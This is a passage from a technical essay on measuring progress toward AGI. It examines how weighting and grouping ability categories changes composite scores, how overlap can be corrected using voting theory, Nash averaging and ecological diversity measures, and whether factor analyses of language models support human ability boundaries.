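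The coevolution paper also tests its grouping. It compares GPT-5's combined fluid and crystallized score with a typical older adult's and gets a ratio of 0.543. The ratio stays between 0.516 and 0.550 however vision and hearing are assigned to the two dimensions. Moving long-term memory from crystallized to fluid ability raises the ratio to 0.658, and omitting it raises the ratio to 0.719. The paper describes the ratio as a calibration for its equations, not a validated comparison of human and machine intelligence. That caution seems right, since moving one ability can change the ratio by more than a fifth.

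### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The most detailed alternative to the AGI Score is Google DeepMind's framework, which Ryan Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It also has ten categories, called faculties, but draws them from psychology and neuroscience more broadly. Burnell and colleagues describe the list as a starting point, not a definitive account of the mind. They expect that some human faculties may not matter for machines and that machines will develop abilities people lack.

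Eight of the faculties are basic building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting habits. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that require several basic faculties to work together. Problem solving, for example, depends heavily on planning, reasoning and learning during the task.

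Compared with the AGI Score, this list merges some abilities and separates others. Vision and hearing are separate domains in the AGI Score, but here both fall under perception, along with reading text directly, which people can't do without their senses. Social cognition is a faculty, while its nearest equivalent in the AGI Score, theory of mind, counts for two points. Working memory comes under executive functions because it also draws on attention and sometimes reasoning. Speed isn't a faculty because it partly depends on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it separately across all the faculties.

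The framework's protocol has three stages. Evaluators first test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate a particular ability, vary in difficulty and format, and stay private so that the system can't have seen them in training. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Evaluators then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. This produces a profile of ten percentiles, which the framework doesn't combine into a total.

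Tests for much of this profile didn't exist when the framework came out, and the framework's charts show hypothetical systems. When Google announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing.

Leaving out the total avoids having to weight the faculties against one another, but the same problem arises within each faculty. Evaluators still need a single perception score from tests of vision, hearing and text. Burnell and colleagues say the simplest method is to combine the task results, and suggest that a statistical model of task difficulty and system ability might do better. With simple averaging, a system could be well below the median person at vision but above the median for perception because its hearing is good, and the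 profile would not show the weakness in vision.

### Beating the median on all ten

The number of faculties also matters when Burnell and colleagues interpret the profiles. They say that a system below the human median in one or more faculties shows significant cognitive weaknesses, and that a system above the median in all ten can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the human sample. Very few people would be above the median in all ten, although the second description sounds like a typical person.

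One can work out how few with a simple model. Suppose a person's score in each faculty is the sum of two parts, one shared by all the faculties and one specific to that faculty. Both parts follow a bell curve centred on zero and vary equally, which makes any two faculties correlate at 0.5. A person is above the median in a faculty if the sum is positive, or in other words if

shared part > −(specific part).

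A specific part with its sign reversed still follows the same bell curve. For n faculties, the shared part and the n reversed specific parts are therefore n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. The person is above the median in every faculty only if the shared part is the largest of these draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the largest, so

share of people above the median in every faculty = 1 / (n + 1).

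With ten faculties, this is one person in eleven. The table also gives figures for a correlation of 0.59, the middle of the range that Bryan and Mayer found for broad abilities (own calculations).

| Number of faculties | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 20% |
| 10 | 9% | 12% |
| 20 | 5% | 8% |

Ten out of eleven people would therefore fall below the median in at least one faculty and, by the framework's description, show significant cognitive weaknesses. The description of the stronger profile has a similar problem. A system just above the median in every faculty beats half of the sample in each one, but not the same half each time. By symmetry, only about 9% of people are below the median in all ten faculties, so it beats only these people in every faculty. About 82% would be better than the system in some faculties and worse in others.

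The bar also gets harder to clear as the list of faculties gets longer. If the correlations stayed at 0.5, going from five faculties to twenty would cut the share of people who clear it from 17% to 5%. The drop would probably be smaller, because the parts of a divided faculty are likely to correlate more strongly than separate faculties do. Still, splitting can't make the bar easier to clear if the system has to pass each part as well as the whole. Merging can make it easier by hiding a weakness.

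Measurement error has the same effect. Burnell and colleagues point out that scores will be uncertain, partly because AI systems can give different answers when they repeat the same task. Suppose a system really is above the median in every faculty, and the tests for each faculty have a 90% chance of showing it. If the errors are independent, the system would pass all the tests 59% of the time with five faculties, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty (own arithmetic). Evaluators who added faculties would need more precise tests of each one to give the system the same chance of passing.

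A test that requires a system to reach the human median in every faculty is, in one way, less sensitive to the list of faculties than an average is. Burnell and colleagues admit that learning and memory are hard to separate. A system that forgets everything between sessions might fall below the median in one of them or in both, depending on how evaluators classify the failure. Failing both would lower an average twice as much as failing one, but either result would fail the test. The choice of list matters mainly when it merges a weak ability with a strong one.

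### Reynolds's range of weights

Reynolds accepts that equal weights are a choice but still keeps the total. He would weight each domain by its causal centrality, meaning how much the rest of the mind depends on it, and publish a range of totals instead of one.

He distinguishes three kinds of centrality. An ability can be central because others build on it, because losing it would harm many others, or because it keeps performance stable. The three needn't agree. Processing speed isn't a foundation for other abilities, for instance, but losing it would hurt performance in many areas. Researchers can't ethically disable parts of people's minds to measure such effects, so Reynolds falls back on his mix of human loadings and structural judgment. As a formula, the mix is

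weight = λ × (share of general-factor loadings) + (1 − λ) × (share of assumed structural importance),

with λ between 0.6 and 0.9. As an example of how to report the result, he gives an equal-weight score of 58% next to a range of 52% to 61%. If the two scores are within five points of each other, he would call equal weighting harmless, and a gap of more than ten would be a warning that the profile is uneven in ways that matter.

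The total varies linearly with λ, so the width of the range is 0.3 times the difference between the total based on the loadings alone and the total based on structural importance alone. A range from 52% to 61% therefore implies that these two totals are 30 points apart (own arithmetic). The published range looks modest partly because Reynolds lets λ vary over only three tenths of its possible values. He does this because he trusts decades of human data more than his own structural judgments.

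His range covers changes to the domains' weights but not to how abilities are grouped into domains, because the ten domains are fixed in both parts of the formula. Each domain's share is its loading divided by the sum of all the loadings. If all ten domains had the same loading, each would get 10%. If a grader then split one into two domains that each kept this loading, the pair would get 2/11 of the weight, or 18%, no matter how much the grader trusted the human data. On his illustrative weights, merging storage and retrieval into one domain with the 7% that each has now, and rescaling the rest, would raise GPT-5's total from 64% to 67% (own arithmetic).

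Reynolds also proposes replacing his estimates with experiments on AI systems. A laboratory would deliberately weaken one ability, such as storage, and measure the average drop across the other domains. This would improve on borrowing human loadings because it would show how abilities depend on each other in the system itself. But the average would still depend on how the list divides those domains. If the list divided mathematics into five domains, weakening reasoning would cause five large drops instead of one, and reasoning would look more central. To account for this uncertainty, Reynolds would have to repeat the calculation on several defensible lists and publish the full range of results.

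Grouping also affects how central an ability looks in his illustrative weights. Storage and retrieval each count for less than hearing, but together they count for as much as reasoning. Long-term memory therefore looks central as a single ability but fairly minor when split into storage and retrieval.

### The cost of giving up the total

If the right list depends on the purpose, a company could choose the list that makes its system look best and then find a purpose that justifies it. Requiring evaluators to publish their list before they see any results would prevent the crudest version of this, and Reynolds proposes such advance registration for other parts of his tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* goes further by proposing to check who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who can change it and who certifies the results. These checks seem more useful than arguing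 over whether the true number of abilities is eight or ten, though they would take far more work than reading a percentage.

A profile is also harder to use in a rule. Reynolds suggests that governments could monitor systems that score above 60%, review the safety of those above 75% and apply the strictest rules above 90%, with separate requirements for how stable the abilities are. He says the thresholds are only illustrative. But his sample range of 52% to 61% includes the first threshold, so a regulator couldn't tell from it whether to monitor the system. A regulator with only a profile would have to set a threshold for each faculty, or decide which faculties matter for the danger in question. For cyberattacks, planning and reasoning probably matter much more than recognising faces. Such a rule would be better targeted, but regulators would have to decide which abilities to include for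 each new danger.

Progress over time is also harder to summarise without a total score. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains of the AGI Score, so a reader can see that it was ahead without knowing any weights, but there is no single measure of how far ahead. And if one system were better at reasoning and another at remembering, their profiles wouldn't show which was closer to AGI. People who hold the purpose-relative view can say that this question has no answer until someone explains what they want to know. They may well be right, but it is still the question most people want a measure of progress toward AGI to answer.

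## The case for correcting for overlap between categories

A grader could still use a total score without first finding the right number of categories, by giving overlapping categories less weight. Two categories that measured almost the same thing would together count as roughly one, while categories with nothing in common would each keep their full weight. The total would then depend much less on whether the list had eight categories or fourteen. Researchers in voting theory, machine learning and ecology have each worked out versions of this idea, though none had human ability lists in mind.

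At minimum, a scoring method must leave the total unchanged when an exact duplicate of a category is added. Equal weighting fails this test. If a grader listed mathematics again as "quantitative ability", with the same tests, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 670 / 11 = 61% (own arithmetic). A method that passed would split mathematics' original 10% weight between the two entries, and the total would stay at 57%.

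### Independence of clones

The requirement comes from the study of elections. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

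Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether someone from the group wins or, if an outsider wins, which outsider it is.

Clones can also help each other. The Borda rule gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. If three voters prefer Ann to Bob and two prefer Bob to Ann, Ann wins by 3 points to 2. If Ben then joins and all five voters rank him just below Bob, Bob wins by 7 points to 6. Some rules, such as the alternative vote, avoid both problems. The alternative vote eliminates the last-placed candidate and passes those votes to each voter's next choice, so Charlotte's votes would have gone to Michelle.

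*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) likens comparing AI systems to an election in which the systems are candidates and the tasks are voters. Two people who always agree should still each get a full vote. Benchmark designers have no such duty to tasks, so they can give two similar tasks the combined weight of one.

### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that finds duplicates from the scores alone. It uses a game between two players who both see the full table of results. One chooses a mix of AI systems to get a high average score, and the other chooses a mix of tasks to get a low one. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. Each task's share of the mix becomes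 its weight, and each system's score is its weighted average over the tasks.

A duplicate task gives the second player no new option, so it only takes part of the original's weight. The same holds for duplicate systems when systems compete against each other. Suppose A almost always beats B, B almost always beats C, and C almost always beats A. The three are equally good, but adding a copy of C makes B look best on an ordinary average because B now beats two of its three opponents. Nash averaging splits C's original one-third weight equally between the two copies, giving each a sixth, and all four systems remain tied.

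Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. Programs had seemed better than people on these games, but with this method people tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers concluded that the collection had too many games that suited the programs and too few that tested specifically human skills.

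Nash averaging would work badly on the AGI Score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have 0% in long-term memory storage, so the second player would put all the weight there and both models would score 0%. Regrouping would still change the total, because storage and retrieval aren't exact duplicates. Merging them would raise both models' scores to 20% (own arithmetic, using the domain scores without rescaling). In both cases, the two models would tie, which would hide all the progress between them.

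*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes the related criticism that the method may judge systems on only a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. It also objects that a method that ignores copies of a task gives users no way to give an important task more weight. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that users lose control of the weights and that the method can't detect differences between tasks unless some system in the table scores differently on them.

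A small change in the results can also shift the weights abruptly. In one example, it cuts a system's weight from half of the total to zero. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of an older voting method called maximal lotteries, and that some later extensions of it no longer guarantee that copies have no effect.

### Weights that allow for near-copies

Two categories on an ability list are rarely exact copies, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer look for weights that change gradually as two tasks become more alike. Their method requires the benchmark designer to supply a measure of how far apart any two tasks are.

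The designer represents each task as a point in space, with similar tasks close together, and draws a ball of the same radius around every point. A task's weight is its share of the total volume the balls cover, with any region where balls overlap divided equally among the tasks whose balls contain it. A task far from the others gets the full volume of its ball, while two tasks at almost the same point split almost all of their volume between them.

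The simplest case has all the tasks on a line, where a ball of radius r is an interval of length 2r. If two tasks are a distance d apart, with d no greater than 2r, and far from everything else, their intervals together cover 2r + d, and each task gets half of that. Compared with an isolated task,

weight of each = ½ + d / (4r).

Each domain therefore gets half weight when d is zero, three-quarters weight when d equals r, and full weight when the intervals no longer overlap. If storage and retrieval were a distance r apart and the other domains were far away, GPT-5's total would be 58.9% (own arithmetic).

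Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that every task gets some weight, that tasks in symmetrical positions get equal weights, and that near-copies get nearly equal weights. Small changes in the tasks' positions change the weights only slightly. Adding a near-copy of a task has almost no effect on the weights of tasks more than 2r away from it. These guarantees hold only for Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Calculating the weights exactly becomes impractical for long lists, but a computer can estimate them by sampling random points. A list of ten domains would be easy.

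One might also want a group of near-copies to keep exactly the weight that a single category would have, but Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this requirement conflicts with the others. If a list contains mathematics and three closely related memory domains, memory as a whole would get half of the weight. If the three domains are equally similar, each should get a sixth. But if storage and retrieval are much closer to each other than to working memory, they could count as near-copies within memory, which would give working memory a quarter and the other two an eighth each. All three domains can be arbitrarily close together in both cases, so a tiny change in their positions could cause a large change in their weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer give up the exact group total to avoid this. Otherwise, the dispute over whether to split memory would recur within the memory group.

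### Similarity between species

Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure how diverse a community is. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, complain that the usual measures treat six species of barnacle as being as diverse as six dramatically different species. These measures depend only on the number of species and how common each one is.

Leinster and Cobbold add a similarity z for every pair of species, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Let pᵢ be the share of the community that belongs to species i. In one version of their measure,

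diversity = 1 ÷ (sum over all i and j of pᵢ × zᵢⱼ × pⱼ).

The sum is the average similarity between two organisms picked at random. If n equally abundant species have nothing in common, the formula gives a diversity of n, so one can read the result as an effective number of species.

In an example from Tom Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), three wholly distinct species make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a community, and biologists then split the largest into two equal halves because of new genetic evidence. If the halves are treated as completely different, diversity on the formula above rises from 2.17 to 3.57, or by 64%. If they have a similarity of 0.9, it rises only to 2.26, or by 4% (own arithmetic). If they were identical, it would not change. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) notes that the division into species may be somewhat artificial, but that similarity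 coefficients reduce the problem.

The same theory leads to a rule for weights. In a pond with two very similar species of frog and one species of newt, the most diverse mix isn't a third of each, because that would be two thirds frog. If the frogs were identical, it would be a quarter of each frog species and half newts. For real frogs it lies somewhere in between. To find it, one looks for weights such that, for every species i,

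sum over all j of zᵢⱼ × wⱼ = 1.

When a species resembles many others, their weights already make up much of its sum, so it needs less weight of its own. Dividing each weight by the total of all the weights gives each species' share.

### Storage and retrieval with a measured overlap

This rule carries over to ability scores. Suppose storage and retrieval have a similarity of z and all the other domains are completely distinct. The eight other domains each get a weight of 1, and the pair must satisfy

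storage weight + z × retrieval weight = 1

retrieval weight + z × storage weight = 1.

Each therefore gets a weight of 1 / (1 + z). The other eight domain scores add up to 530 for GPT-5, and the pair scores 0 and 40, so its total is

(530 + 40 / (1 + z)) / (8 + 2 / (1 + z)) = (570 + 530z) / (10 + 8z).

The table gives the results for both models (own arithmetic).

| Similarity z | Weight of each memory domain | Pair's share of the total | GPT-5 | GPT-4 |
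|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully split) | 1 | 20% | 57.0 | 27.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 16.7% | 58.5 | 27.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 14.3% | 59.6 | 27.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 12.5% | 60.5 | 27.7 |
| 1 (fully merged) | 0.50 | 11.1% | 61.1 | 27.8 |

The two lists, which previously seemed like rival theories of memory, become the ends of a scale. Two graders who disagreed about whether to merge the domains could try to measure z instead, and if one settled on 0.4 and the other on 0.6, their totals for GPT-5 would differ by only about 0.8 points. The method also reduces the effect of arbitrary splits. Splitting speed into two halves that both score 30% lowers GPT-5's total by 2.5 points under equal weighting, but by only 0.1 points with the correction if the halves have a similarity of 0.9 (own arithmetic).

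At z = 1, the two equations become the same and fix only the sum of the two weights. How that sum is divided wouldn't matter for true duplicates, since both would have the same score. But GPT-5 scores 0% on storage and 40% on retrieval, so its total could be anywhere from 58.9% to 63.3% depending on the split. The table uses an equal split, which seems the natural choice, but two abilities with such different scores can hardly be identical in GPT-5.

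The rule can also produce negative weights. Suppose visual working memory had its own domain, with a similarity of 0.6 to vision and 0.6 to the rest of working memory, and that those two domains had nothing in common. Its weight would be −0.71 before rescaling (own arithmetic), so a system would lose points by getting better at it. The most diverse mix in that case leaves the domain out, which avoids the negative weight but gives systems no credit for the ability. Berriaud and Wattenhofer's method doesn't have this problem.

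### Measuring the similarity

Correlations between people's test scores are the obvious source for z, but a grader would need them for all 45 pairs of domains. In people, broad abilities correlate at about 0.59 on average. If every pair of domains had that similarity, all ten domains would get equal weights and GPT-5's total would again be 57%. If the grader used 0.59 for storage and retrieval but treated every other pair as distinct, the total would be 60% (own arithmetic). A correction is justified only if storage and retrieval overlap more than other pairs do, so the worked example overstates the effect of any given z when the other domains also overlap.

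The grader must also choose how to turn correlations into similarities. They could use the correlation or its square, which is the share of variation that two abilities have in common. For data on distances, Leinster and Cobbold suggest setting the similarity z to e^(−ud), where d is the distance and u is a constant the user chooses. Doubling u squares every similarity, so a z of 0.5 becomes 0.25 and GPT-5's total in the worked example falls from 59.6% to 58.5%.

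Different assumptions about similarity can reverse a comparison. *Entropy and Diversity* describes butterflies in two layers of an Ecuadorian rain forest. The canopy is at least as diverse as the understorey if all species count as completely distinct. But most canopy butterflies belong to a single genus, and if species in the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the understorey is more diverse on most versions of the measure. The book treats such reversals as informative and points out that assuming species have nothing in common "is a *choice*" too. Equal weights in the AGI Score are also a choice, which makes sense if all ten domains overlap equally but not if some overlap much more than others.

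The hardest question is whose scores to use when measuring correlations between domains. Human correlations may describe AI systems badly. Using AI scores instead requires results from many systems, and the official table has only two. Seven domains rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so any two of those seven have a correlation of exactly 1 across the two models. If a grader therefore gave the seven domains a single weight between them, GPT-5's total would fall to 35% (own arithmetic). A larger sample would help, but adding new systems to it could change the weights and therefore the scores of older systems.

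*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that discretionary choices about weights need to be disclosed even when the underlying theory is borrowed. Publishing a table of similarities between categories would be a good way to do this, because critics could challenge a particular number instead of the whole list of categories.

### Overlapping abilities can both be necessary

Two abilities can be correlated across people even though each is indispensable. For example, a person needs both a heart and lungs, and if people with strong hearts tended to have strong lungs, that would be no reason to halve the importance of each. A doctor who knows the condition of one could make a decent guess about the other in a population where everyone has both, but the guess would be useless for someone who has no lungs.

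Reynolds objects that, under equal weighting, a system can earn nine points for scoring 90% on speed while scoring zero on storage. Correcting for overlap makes this leniency slightly worse, because setting z to 1 between storage and retrieval raises GPT-5's total by four points while its storage score stays at zero.

A supporter could reply that the correction is only meant to stop graders from counting the same evidence twice. If two tests measured the same thing in AI systems, their results would agree, and dropping one would lose nothing. This is a fair defence of corrections based on how AI systems perform, but it doesn't help much with corrections based on human data, which could halve the weight of a test that reveals a serious gap. Even with good AI data, overlap measures only how much new information a category adds, so someone still has to decide how much the ability matters.

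### Abilities missing from the list

Correcting for overlap can't give weight to an ability that nobody tested. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* counts six physical or sensory abilities in McGrew's list of sixteen that the AGI Score leaves out, among them smell, touch and movement. If a grader added all six and GPT-5 scored zero on each, its total would fall to 570 / 16 = 36%. Correcting for overlap would make the drop smaller, but even if the six were identical and counted as one domain, the total would be only 52% (own arithmetic). Whether smell belongs in a test of general intelligence depends on what the test is for, which can't be determined from similarity data.

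### Weights from outside the taxonomy

Weights could also reflect how much tasks matter in the world, measured for example by the hours people spend on them or the wages they earn. Weights based on hours or wages have an advantage over equal shares because splitting a task doesn't change its total weight. If someone spends 30 hours a week on bookkeeping and 10 talking to clients, splitting bookkeeping into invoices and tax returns also splits its 30 hours, so its share stays at 75%. Importance ratings don't add up this way. If a panel rated both tasks five out of five, then gave five to each half of bookkeeping, bookkeeping's share would rise from 50% to 67%.

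Weighting by hours or wages also requires a choice of categories. Counting only paid work leaves out raising children and looking after a home, and weighting by wages counts an hour of a lawyer's reading more than an hour of a cleaner's planning. Turning task weights into ability weights also requires deciding how much each task draws on each ability. If a task's hours are divided equally among the abilities it uses, listing storage and retrieval separately gives memory two shares instead of one.

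## Whether human ability boundaries hold for AI systems

A grader who uses human correlations to correct for overlap assumes that abilities overlap in AI systems as they do in people. Researchers can test this by running a factor analysis on AI models, with benchmarks as the tests. If CHC boundaries held for language models, a model that did surprisingly well on one reasoning test would tend to do surprisingly well on others, and tests of knowledge, mathematics and reading would each form their own group. Studies since 2023 have found between one and eight factors. No study's factors match the CHC list, though each study covers at most a few of CHC's broad abilities.

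### Factors found in language models

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the largest sample, thousands of freely available models tested on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning puzzles. Kearns kept five factors, three of which explain about 90% of the variation that the puzzles share. One is strongest in simple counting and reading dates, another in detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and the third in tracking objects as people swap them. The second also covers some formal logic. A psychologist might recognise object tracking as something like working memory, but no CHC broad ability combines detecting sarcasm with formal logic.

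Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors, with boundaries in unexpected places. Two tests of whether one sentence follows from another fell under different factors. Mathematics had no factor of its own. One mathematics test shared a factor with a test of faithful summarising, while school-level word problems loaded most strongly on a factor dominated by factual and medical questions. Some of the eight factors are also weak. No test loads above 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgment, so that factor explains at most 14% of the variation in any test with a positive loading (own arithmetic). When Maimon and colleagues tried six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, and when they tried nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number. They also required the factors to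 be uncorrelated, which makes their list hard to compare with CHC broad abilities, since those correlate substantially.

At the other extreme, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that a single component accounts for 90% of the variation across five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% typical of human tests. Parallel analysis supported keeping only that component. After the general component was removed, competition mathematics still grouped with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, so the two kinds of mathematics were separate here too.

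Removing the general component from the five benchmark scores makes negative correlations among the remainders almost unavoidable. The benchmarks load nearly equally on that component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation must be −1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25 (own calculation). The paper reports an average of −0.24 and interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. Because removing the general component would produce about the same average anyway, the negative average is no evidence of a trade-off.

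*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found one general factor. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) found three factors in a causal chain, running from general problem-solving through following instructions to mathematical reasoning. CHC theory places the broad abilities side by side, with no such chain between them.

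*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. Its first author, Ryan Burnell, later led Google DeepMind's framework. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto kept three components because using three gave the best predictions of performance on other tasks, although one component alone accounted for about 80% of the variation.

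In 2024, Ilić and Gignac made the most direct test of CHC boundaries. According to Kearns, they assigned benchmarks to abilities such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge, but couldn't get a model with those divisions to fit. The model that fit had a general factor and a second factor that combined reading and writing with domain-specific knowledge.

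| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Exploratory factor analysis | 5 |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Exploratory factor analysis | 8 |
| Jin and colleagues | Over 1,500 | 6 | Causal model | 3 |
| Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto | 77 | 7 | Principal components | 3 |
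| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | 2 |
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | HELM benchmark collection | Exploratory factor analysis | 3 |

### Why the counts differ

The choice of tests partly explains how many factors each study found. Five benchmarks cannot reveal ten abilities, and the study with the most tests also found the most factors. Most of the benchmarks use only text and measure knowledge, language, mathematics or reasoning, so they provide almost no evidence on whether hearing, vision and long-term storage are separate abilities in AI systems. Ilić and Gignac's result therefore counts against a few of the human boundaries and leaves the rest untested.

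The models also aren't independent of one another the way people in a psychological study usually are. Many entries on public leaderboards are adapted from the same base model, the model produced by initial training. If one popular base model happened to be good at both sarcasm and logic, hundreds of models adapted from it could make the two look like one ability. Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models, which cut their sample from 3,862 to 591, and Jin and colleagues treat the base model as a common cause that the analysis has to control for. Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results, so the sample of 4,395 models contains far fewer independent cases. Even unrelated models learn from much of the same internet text, and their developers often aim for high scores on the same benchmarks.

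Model size also makes the scores correlate, because larger models tend to do better at most things. In Kearns's data, the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) explains between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores on each puzzle type. If two puzzle types had only size in common, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with size, which is at most √0.52 × √0.52 = 0.52 (own arithmetic, approximate because Kearns fitted curves). The actual average correlation is 0.64, and it is still 0.48 after Kearns removes the effect of size. Parameter count therefore can't explain all of the overlap, though it is an incomplete measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training data.

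Kearns nevertheless argues that the general factor is mainly a proxy for size. In a standard analysis, one dominant factor explained 72% of the shared variation, but in a model that included size, the largest factor explained only 41%. However, that model also rescaled the scores to account for guessing and for scores levelling off near the maximum. Rescaling without including size gave almost the same result, with the three main factors at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor seems to have split mostly because of the rescaling, so it may be hard to read the number of AI abilities directly from the data.

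Time has an effect similar to size because later models are better at nearly everything. When *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removes the trend over time, the general component's share falls from 90% to 77%. Its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among models from the following six months. The paper attributes this drop to developers specialising, though each group has only seven models. If so, the factors reflect the industry's stage of development as much as AI itself. All of these studies predate the models of mid-2026, so their results may already be out of date.

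### Abilities that don't vary

Testing more models wouldn't remove a more basic limit. It comes from the formula for a correlation:

correlation of A and B = (covariance of A and B) ÷ (standard deviation of A × standard deviation of B).

If every system scores zero on an ability, the standard deviation of those scores and their covariance with scores on any other ability are both zero. The correlation is then 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, so the ability can't load on any factor or form one of its own. A factor analysis of systems that all score zero on long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 do, would have to leave that ability out, whether or not it was essential to general intelligence.

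Full marks cause the same problem. Once leading models all score above 90% on a benchmark, their scores hardly vary and the benchmark becomes useless for factor analysis. If every system reached an AGI Score of 100%, factor analysis would not identify any of the abilities they all had.

Small differences between systems don't help much either. Suppose one of twenty systems gained perfect storage while the others stayed at zero. The correlation between storage and any other ability would then be

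z ÷ √(20 − 1),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the new system exceeds the average on the other ability. If it were two standard deviations above average in reasoning, storage and reasoning would correlate at 0.46. If it were average in reasoning, they would correlate at zero (own calculation). The apparent relationship between memory and reasoning would depend entirely on which company got storage working first.

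Correlations also don't depend on how high the scores are. Suppose three systems score 10%, 20% and 30% in vision and 70%, 80% and 90% in mathematics. The correlation is 1, so a factor analysis would treat vision and mathematics as one ability, although each system scores 60 points lower in vision. AI systems can therefore have a strong general factor and still be much better at some things than others, so GPT-5's very uneven profile doesn't show that they lack one.

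### Should a measure of AGI keep human categories?

Hendrycks and colleagues use human categories because they consider people "the only existing example of general intelligence". Because they define AGI by a human standard, one can defend their categories as a list of requirements. Two abilities may both be necessary even if they usually go together, just as a person needs both a heart and lungs. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to test abilities separately because a system might complete a general task by using one ability to make up for lacking another.

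Storage is the best example for this side. A list of abilities derived only from AI data would omit storage for as long as no system had it, which is when including it matters most for measuring the distance to human-level ability.

Critics can argue that a human category may not measure anything definite in a machine. Kearns calls it misguided to apply CHC theory to language models from the top down, because people don't have scaling laws (regular relationships between a model's size and its performance) and don't risk having seen the test questions in training. On this view, a score for "working memory" is useful only if it helps predict how the system will do on other working-memory tasks.

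Haznitrama and colleagues provide some evidence for this worry. They adapted a test of spatial working memory in which the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 90% without a record of their moves and 98% with one. Much of their difficulty was therefore in remembering where they had looked. The AI models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 63% to 99% when the researchers added text to the pictures, although the text contained no new information.

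A person who scored low on this test would probably have forgotten something, while a model that scored low would probably have had trouble working with a picture. Switching between pictures and text did not significantly change people's scores. This suggests that the boundary between text and images could matter more in AI systems than the human boundary between working memory and vision. The evidence is only suggestive because it compares average scores, and identifying separate factors requires correlations. The sample of people was also very small, and the models always had a record of their moves.

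The requirements argument seems to be a strong reason to test memory, hearing and other human abilities, whatever AI data show, but it is a much weaker reason to put the boundaries between them in any particular place. An AI system that has to remember what it learned yesterday still has to do so whether memory counts as one category or three. The main evidence that broad abilities are real divisions comes from correlations among people's test scores, and nobody has found the same divisions among AI systems.

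### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A fair study would need many systems from separate developers, with few shared base models. It would also need at least three or four tests for each of the ten domains, at a difficulty where some systems succeed and others fail. Researchers could fit a model with the ten human domains and compare it with alternatives, such as one that groups tests by text, images and sound. If the human domains best predicted the correlations among systems released later, that would be good evidence the boundaries hold for AI. If tests from different domains consistently grouped together, as sarcasm and logic did for Kearns, the human boundaries would look much less useful as descriptions of AI.

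Researchers could apply Cattell's test to storage by checking whether its parts change together, instead of waiting for systems to differ. A developer could train a system to remember names and faces between sessions, then check whether it also got better at recalling stories and lists. If it did, but did no better on fluency tests, that would support separating storage from retrieval, at least in that system. If it improved only on names and faces, even storage would be too broad a category.

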